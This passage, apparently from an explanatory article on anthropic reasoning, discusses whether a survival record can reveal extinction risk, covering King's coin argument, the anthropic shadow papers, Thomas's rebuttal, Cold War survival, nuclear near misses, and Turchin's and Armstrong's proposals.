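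A version with ten rounds, in which anyone who survives all ten goes free, shows why. If you quit after one head, an eighth of your branches survive if the gun is loaded and five-eighths if it is empty. If you play to the end, about one in a thousand survive if it is loaded and all of them if it is empty. Playing on saves more branches on average, about 50 per cent against 37.5. But if the gun is loaded, playing on halves your branches ten times, while quitting halves them three times. Averaged over the two possibilities, playing on halves them five times and quitting fewer than two.

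Another commenter suggested that people may really be expressing this kind of preference when they talk about anthropic evidence. If so, they don't need a run of heads as evidence, since a single head is enough to make such a person quit. The preference also counts against Yudkowsky's plan, because someone who dreads each halving of the surviving branches won't want to destroy more of them after an attack.

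### King's deadly coin

In 2023 Christopher King gave a more general argument for choosing a policy before the danger begins. He imagined that people who die become ghosts, who continue to exist but cannot affect the world. Because ghosts can't affect anything, the best policy is the same whether a person will become a ghost or simply die. Someone who will become a ghost never stops existing, so they have no missing observations to correct for and should use ordinary Bayesian reasoning. King argued that everyone else should therefore use it too.

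He illustrated this with a coin whose sides are marked "zero" and "one". You think the coin is equally likely to be fair or to always land zero. Before each flip, you state the probability p that it will land one, and your friend Timmy receives 1000(1 − (p − x)²) cookies, where x is the number that comes up. This rule rewards honest forecasts. If the coin lands one, Timmy still gets his cookies, but you die and the game ends.

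The coin has landed on zero seven times, and the best forecast of your chance of dying on the next flip is 1/258, or about 0.4 per cent. To see why, consider 256 equally probable games. In 128 of them the coin always lands on zero, and you reach the eighth flip in all 128. In the other 128 the coin is fair, and you reach the eighth flip in only one. So you are alive in 129 games, and in one of them you have an even chance of dying. This is the ordinary Bayesian answer. If you learned nothing from your survival, you would still think the coin as likely to be fair as to always land on zero, and you would put the chance of death at 25 per cent. Planning to give that forecast loses Timmy about 30 cookies on average at that flip alone.

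The argument assumes that you care what happens after you die, but dropping that assumption doesn't bring back the 25 per cent. If you counted only the cookies Timmy gets when you survive, you would always forecast a zero chance of death.

Seven safe flips are evidence of safety because each flip could have killed you if the coin was fair, but a collider that breaks down before any collisions has put nobody at risk. King added that if such failures were evidence that a working LHC would destroy the world, they would be just as good evidence that it would discover the Higgs boson or permanently change the colour of the sky.

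### Repeated rescue and the "anthropic angel"

King accepted that a very long run of lucky escapes would need explaining, but he thought it would be evidence of something that prevents the disaster, which he called an "anthropic angel". The angel needn't be supernatural; one commenter's example was an incompetent cleaning company that keeps breaking the collider.

The more often a mechanism has stopped the collider, the more you should expect it to work next time, whatever it is. King said that after a long run of accidents he would not protest against further attempts to start the LHC, though he allowed that someone who feared the angel might fail could still be cautious. On this reasoning, Yudkowsky's plan would be useless as well as cruel, because whatever stopped the machine 100 times would probably stop it after the attack too.

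A commenter challenged King's reasoning with a game in which you flip several coins together and die only if all of them come up 1. With two coins, you might survive many rounds and see each coin come up 1, but never both at once. You would then know that both coins can come up 1 and, if they are fair, that your chance of dying in the next round is one in four, even though you have survived every round so far. King agreed with the figure but said that death was irrelevant to it. If two 1s won you a diamond instead, your chance of winning in the next round would also be one in four, even though you had never won before.

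The two largely came to agree, and the commenter proposed a better model of the LHC, with one hidden coin. The visible coins represent the parts that must work before there can be a collision, and the hidden coin represents whether the collision would be fatal. Whenever a visible coin lands zero, you survive however the hidden coin lands, so you learn nothing about it.

King's method is harder to apply to dangers that predate the person reasoning about them, since nobody can choose a policy before they exist. One commenter illustrated this with a fantasy story in which a world that has survived more than a thousand attacks summons a hero from elsewhere. The inhabitants can count the survival they witnessed as evidence that something protects them. But if many worlds are under attack and each summons a hero at random, a hero can only arrive in a world that has survived. The hero and the inhabitants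 can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same record.

King conceded that the two should technically start from different priors. He also noted that the Cold War ended before he was born, so he could not have chosen a policy for it in advance. He still thought it very unnatural to suppose that the risk of nuclear war had changed just when he was born. In a comment on *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, he suggested another approach, which is to ignore worlds where he doesn't exist when choosing his policy, because it can't matter there. He said this gives approximately the same results as SIA.

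## Can a record we had to survive tell us the risk of extinction?

Nobody can observe their own extinction, and people have drawn two different conclusions from this. Some of Yudkowsky's commenters argued that a string of odd breakdowns is evidence of danger, while researchers who study natural disasters have claimed that a long history of survival is no evidence of safety. No asteroid or volcano has ever wiped out life on Earth, but we would find that in our record however often they wipe out life on planets like ours. The anthropic shadow is the set of catastrophes that cannot appear in our record because they would have prevented our existence. The term is also used for the bias that some researchers think the shadow causes.

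Both claims rest on comparing hypotheses only among survivors, which leaves out how probable survival was under each hypothesis. Since every survivor has a record without an extinction, the record then seems to give them no evidence about the risk of extinction.

### Why the record might mislead

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, warned against taking comfort from life's survival for nearly four billion years. Even if something sterilised the average region of space every 10,000 years, they argued, any observers would find themselves somewhere that had so far escaped. The risk of vacuum decay is the hardest to assess by observation. We can see that no other planet in the solar system has turned into a black hole, but a vacuum bubble would expand at the speed of light, so it would kill us at the moment it became visible.

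To get round this, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions of space would last long enough to form a planet so late, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied a model of how many habitable planets form at each time t by exp(−t/τ), the chance that a region lasts until t if decay strikes every τ years on average. An observer's chance of living on a planet that formed as late as ours is below 5 per cent if τ is less than 2.5 billion years, and below 0.1 per cent if τ is less than 1.1 billion. They also assumed that nature produces dangerous collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, which put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

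The physicist Adrian Kent objected to both steps in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005). He pointed out that the dating method works only for catastrophes that can stop a planet from forming. An asteroid can destroy only a planet that already exists, so late planets are as likely as early ones to survive for any given time, and we can't infer the asteroid risk from the Earth's formation date. This objection doesn't apply to vacuum decay, which would ruin a region of space permanently. But Kent added that, on cautious assumptions, the risk from accelerators could be a tenth of the natural risk instead of a thousandth.

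Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named and quantified this bias in *Anthropic Shadow*. In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has an even chance of happening in a million years (P = 0.5), and humanity has a one in ten chance of surviving it (Q = 0.1). Out of 20 such histories, on average ten have no eruption, and humanity survives in only one of the ten that do. Survivors therefore exist in 11 histories, only one of which contains an eruption. Judging from their records, they would put the chance of an eruption at 1/11, but the true chance is 1/2, which is 5.5 times as high.

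The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone. They accused the LHC safety report of relying on such estimates, because part of its case was the solar system's long survival.

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) tested how large the bias could be. They first calculated an upper limit on the risk while ignoring the bias. If natural causes have a constant chance μ of ending humanity each year, the chance of surviving t years is exp(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. With an annual risk of one in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long is only about one in a million, so they considered the true risk almost certain to be lower.

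But a species may need a long time to produce scientists, so that only lucky species survive long enough to estimate their risk of extinction. In Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' simplest model of this delay, the bound on the risk rose by less than a factor of two. If extinction rates were high, the few species that produced scientists would mostly have done so early, and those scientists would look back on a short history. The exception is if producing scientists always takes a fixed time. If it always took 200,000 years, having survived that long would seem to tell us nothing about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought such a fixed time implausible, partly because people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

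### Thomas's reply

The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks the record needs no correction, even on a rigid schedule. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, considers someone who looks back on n periods and finds that life survived k eruptions. The probability of such a record is proportional to

Pᵏ (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ

The first part is the chance of k periods with an eruption and n − k without one. The last part, Qᵏ, is the chance that life survives all k eruptions. To estimate P, you compare how probable different values of P make the record. Qᵏ is the same for all of them, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The rest is the formula for a coin that lands heads k times in n tosses, which is largest when P = k/n. If a long record shows eruptions in one period out of 11, you can be confident that the true chance is close to 1/11.

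Ćirković and colleagues wrote down the same formula when they extended their model to a series of disasters. They started there by treating all values of the two chances as equally likely. Under that assumption, the formula gives the same estimate of P as it would for a coin.

The figure of 5.5 is the right answer to a different question. If you already know that P is 1/2, you should expect survivors to find eruptions in about 1/11 of their past. It doesn't follow that survivors who find 1/11 should believe that P is 1/2. Thomas explains the difference with three claims:

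- (A) Long survival is evidence that potentially deadly events are rare.
- (B) Once you have taken survival into account, the observed frequency is evidence for a true rate above it.
- (C) The two effects cancel, leaving an estimate close to the observed frequency.

The numbers below, which are not from Thomas's paper, show this for 11 periods with one eruption and Q = 0.1.

| | If P = 1/2 | If P = 1/11 |
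|---|---|---|
| Chance that life survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance that survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 9.9% |
| Chance of both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

The second row favours P = 1/2 by about four to one (claim B), but the first favours P = 1/11 by about 280 to one (claim A). Together they favour P = 1/11 by about 72 to one, the same ratio as for a coin that landed heads once in 11 tosses. Thomas calls leaving out the first row a form of base-rate neglect, like trusting a medical test without asking how likely the disease was to begin with.

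He thinks the shadow is appealing because of a misleading comparison with a fishing net. If the net has six-inch holes, you can't learn anything about how many small fish are in the pond from catching none. But if you know that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in this pond, the holes are evidence that there are no small fish, even though the net could not have caught any. Our existence is like the second net, because observers are more likely to be around after n periods if deadly eruptions are rare.

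Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian whose own planet is in no danger. She studies the Earth and sees k eruptions and living people. She would have seen any catastrophe there, even one that killed everyone, so her estimate should be k/n. Jack, a human alive at the same time, knows the same history and knows that Jill exists. The main difference is that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill". Thomas sees no reason why being Jack should be more probable at one eruption rate than at another, so Jack should agree with Jill. Although only Jill could have found the Earth dead, she and Jack now have the same evidence.

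Thomas argues that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues were wrong to take as given that humans became observers at some point. Doing so discards evidence, since a species has to survive to become observers. The full probability is the chance that humanity lasts 200,000 years multiplied by the chance that a species that lasts that long has observers by then. The second chance doesn't depend on the extinction rate, so the original estimate stands.

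Tegmark and Bostrom didn't need to date planets either. About 13.7 billion years have passed since the Big Bang without vacuum decay destroying us. By their own 5 per cent standard, that puts τ above 4.5 billion years, a stronger bound than their 2.5 billion. If Thomas is right, the LHC safety report could legitimately count the Earth's survival as evidence.

### When should belief match chance?

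Thomas's argument depends on the premise that Jack and Jill, before they look at the record, should match their beliefs to the known chances. If an eruption has chance P, they should assign it probability P. Thomas expects others to contest this premise.

The difficulty comes from imagining people who don't yet know who they are. Your chance of turning out to be Jacob is one in ten in a world of ten people and one in 100 in a world of 100. Learning that you are Jacob therefore multiplies the odds of the smaller world against the larger one by ten. If a coin toss decides how many people there will be, you can match your belief to the coin's chance before you learn who you are or afterwards, but not both. The conflict disappears if your existence is evidence for more people, as the self-indication assumption (SIA) holds.

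Thomas matches belief to chance afterwards. He thinks it would be unfortunate if our everyday reasoning about coins depended on what we would believe in such a bizarre state of ignorance. Someone who disagrees and rejects SIA ends up with a version of the doomsday argument. But that argument would make Jill more pessimistic too, so it doesn't depend on catastrophes missing from our record.

A 2022 post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, had already reached much the same conclusion using an example in which catastrophes kill nobody but may permanently turn the sky green. People who still have a blue sky will, on average, have seen fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest. They should still estimate the rate by counting catastrophes, because the colour of the sky gives no further evidence about the rate once the count is known. A commenter objected that extinction is different because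 nobody could ever be in the equivalent of the green-sky world, but later withdrew the argument. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues more generally that such selection problems are not unique to observers.

According to the post, the anthropic shadow returns only if there are very many inhabited planets and the reference class includes only observers who live at the same point in their planet's history as we do. The author could not see how to define "the same point" for aliens. The anthropic explanation of the LHC's failures needs very similar conditions.

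The post also gives a practical reason to learn from survival. Suppose you pick one of two guns at random, knowing that one fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pull the trigger on yourself and survive. If you must play again, you can keep the gun or switch. People who plan to keep it survive both rounds about half the time, while people who plan to switch survive about one time in 1,000, because they have to use the dangerous gun in one of the rounds. If surviving the first round were no evidence of which gun you had picked, you would have no reason to keep it rather than switch.

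### What surviving the Cold War shows

The long natural record provides little evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons, because our ancestors didn't have any. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Even if only one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, those odds would make the extinction risk in 1962 more than four times the researchers' most cautious bound for natural causes.

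In *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, Jessica Taylor works out how much our survival since then should count as evidence about the risk. She supposes that a cold war has either a 99 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, and that the two are equally likely at the start. There is only one inhabited world, where a billion people live before the war and another billion live after it if humanity survives. Humanity survives in 1 per cent of the high-risk cases and 90 per cent of the low-risk ones, so someone alive after the war should favour the lower risk by 90 to one.

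SSA and SIA both give this answer. SIA assigns a higher initial probability to safety, because worlds that end early have fewer people in them, but survival then raises that probability less. In *Anthropics made easy?*, Stuart Armstrong attributes the contrary intuition to confusing two questions. One is how likely it is that we survived the Cold War, given that we are here discussing it, and the answer is that we certainly did, however dangerous it was. The question we want to answer is how likely it is that the Cold War was safe, given that we survived. Our survival is evidence that it was safe, because we were more likely to survive a safe Cold War than a dangerous one.

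SSA and SIA agree here because the possibilities that remain after the war all contain the same number of people, two billion. Suppose instead that a low-risk world goes on to have 180 billion people in total, while a high-risk world soon ends with two billion. Under SSA, living this early is 90 times more probable in the high-risk world, which brings the odds back to even. SIA still gives 90 to one in favor of the low-risk world. SSA's shift toward high risk is the doomsday argument again, and it would apply even if no past catastrophe were hidden from us.

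The number of worlds matters too. In Taylor's original example, SSA favours the lower risk by about 48 to one if there are very many worlds, each world has a cold war, and all of them share the same risk. Survival becomes worthless as evidence only when the reference class leaves out everyone who lived before the war.

### Nuclear near misses

The Cold War and the years after it also left a record of incidents that could have ended much worse. In 1961 an American bomber crashed in North Carolina, and a single switch kept one of its two nuclear bombs from detonating. In 1962 Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine that American ships had trapped near Cuba, opposed firing its nuclear torpedo. In 1980 a missile in Arkansas exploded after someone dropped a tool, and the blast threw its warhead clear of the silo. In 1995 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, had to decide whether a scientific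 rocket launched from Norway was an attack.

Some people take such cases as support for many worlds. If each of the four had an even chance of starting a nuclear war, we had a one in 16 chance of escaping them all. That would be remarkable luck in a single world, but if there are many worlds, some are bound to escape. Most people alive today would live in those worlds, because war would have killed most people elsewhere. On this argument, our escape is weak evidence of how dangerous nuclear weapons are.

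Even if there are many worlds, the argument is weaker because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* notes that the selection effect is only as strong as the difference in population between worlds with and without a war. Suppose a war would leave 5 per cent of today's population. If 95 per cent of worlds have had a war, about 51 per cent of the people now alive still live in worlds without one. If no world has had a war, everybody does. So even with the selection effect, not seeing a war favours safety by about two to one. Without the selection effect, it would favour safety by 20 to one.

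Near misses can also be useful evidence without any theory of observers, since people live through them and can study them. They bear on two questions, how often dangerous incidents happen and how often an incident leads to war. An incident that ends harmlessly raises the answer to the first and lowers the answer to the second. If you start by treating all values of both as equally likely, and then see incidents in k out of n years and no war, your estimate for the chance of war next year is

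(k + 1)/(n + 2) × 1/(k + 2)

Over 80 years, four near misses give an estimate of 1.0 per cent and 40 give 1.2 per cent, so the number of near misses alone hardly changes the estimate.

The details of each incident matter more. If four incidents in 80 years each had an even chance of leading to war, the annual risk would be about 2.5 per cent. But four harmless endings are about 16 times as likely if such incidents almost never lead to war as they are if the odds are even, so the case for even odds has to come from engineering reports and testimony about how close each incident came to war.

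### Is the Earth overdue for a catastrophe?

Alexey Turchin and two anonymous co-authors (2022) defend the shadow and worry most about what it would mean for human actions. In their toy example, a natural nuclear reactor in the Earth's core has an even chance of exploding every 100 million years and sterilising the planet. The chance of no explosion in 4.5 billion years would then be about one in 35 trillion. We could still expect tens of millions of years more, enough time to settle other planets. But the Earth might be like an overinflated balloon, which can last for a while if left alone but bursts at the touch of a pin. Turchin calls this anthropic fragility and fears that global warming could be enough to trigger a catastrophe.

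Turchin acknowledges the objection that observers are more likely to find themselves on safe planets, but replies that lucky planets, the risky ones that happened to survive, may be far more common. If 10,000 planets each have a 1 per cent chance of surviving and ten are perfectly safe, about 100 lucky planets will have observers, compared with ten safe ones. The arithmetic is right, but it shows that survival is evidence of safety, because risky planets outnumber safe ones by 1,000 to one at the start and by only ten to one among the survivors. The conclusion that we are probably on a risky planet comes from the starting numbers, which are a question for planetary science. Turchin cites a computer model by Tyrrell in which it depended partly on chance which Earth-like planets stayed habitable.

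The warning about pins does not depend on the anthropic shadow. A record of natural events is a poor guide to what happens when people do something unprecedented, and Jill would say the same from Mars. Turchin's estimates go further by assuming that if past luck has cut the Earth's expected future to a tenth, the warming needed to tip it into a deadly greenhouse state also falls to a tenth, for example from 45°C to 4.5°C. He gives no physical reason why the two should fall together.

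Turchin himself treats survival as evidence about the risk of nuclear war. He counts only people who can think about anthropic reasoning as observers, and he dates the first of them to the 1970s. Even so, he argues that if nuclear war typically came within about ten years, we would be unlikely to find ourselves living so long after the 1970s.

### Armstrong's missing coincidences

Armstrong proposed in *Anthropic signature* that an anthropic shadow might leave a visible pattern. Suppose only a large pandemic during a large recession could destroy civilisation. Survivors would find large pandemics and large recessions in their past, but never both at once, so the two would seem negatively correlated.

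The pattern would be hard to detect. If each disaster has a probability of 1/2 in an average period, removing the fatal combination produces a correlation of −0.5. But if survivors see each disaster in only 1 per cent of years, the correlation is about −0.01, and they would need records covering tens of thousands of years to distinguish it from chance.

Even a long record in which pandemics and recessions never coincided would not show that the combination is deadly. If they occur independently, the chance that they never coincide is the same whether or not a coincidence would kill everyone, as with the collider's failures. Such a record would be better evidence of an ordinary link between the two, such as recessions reducing the travel that spreads disease.
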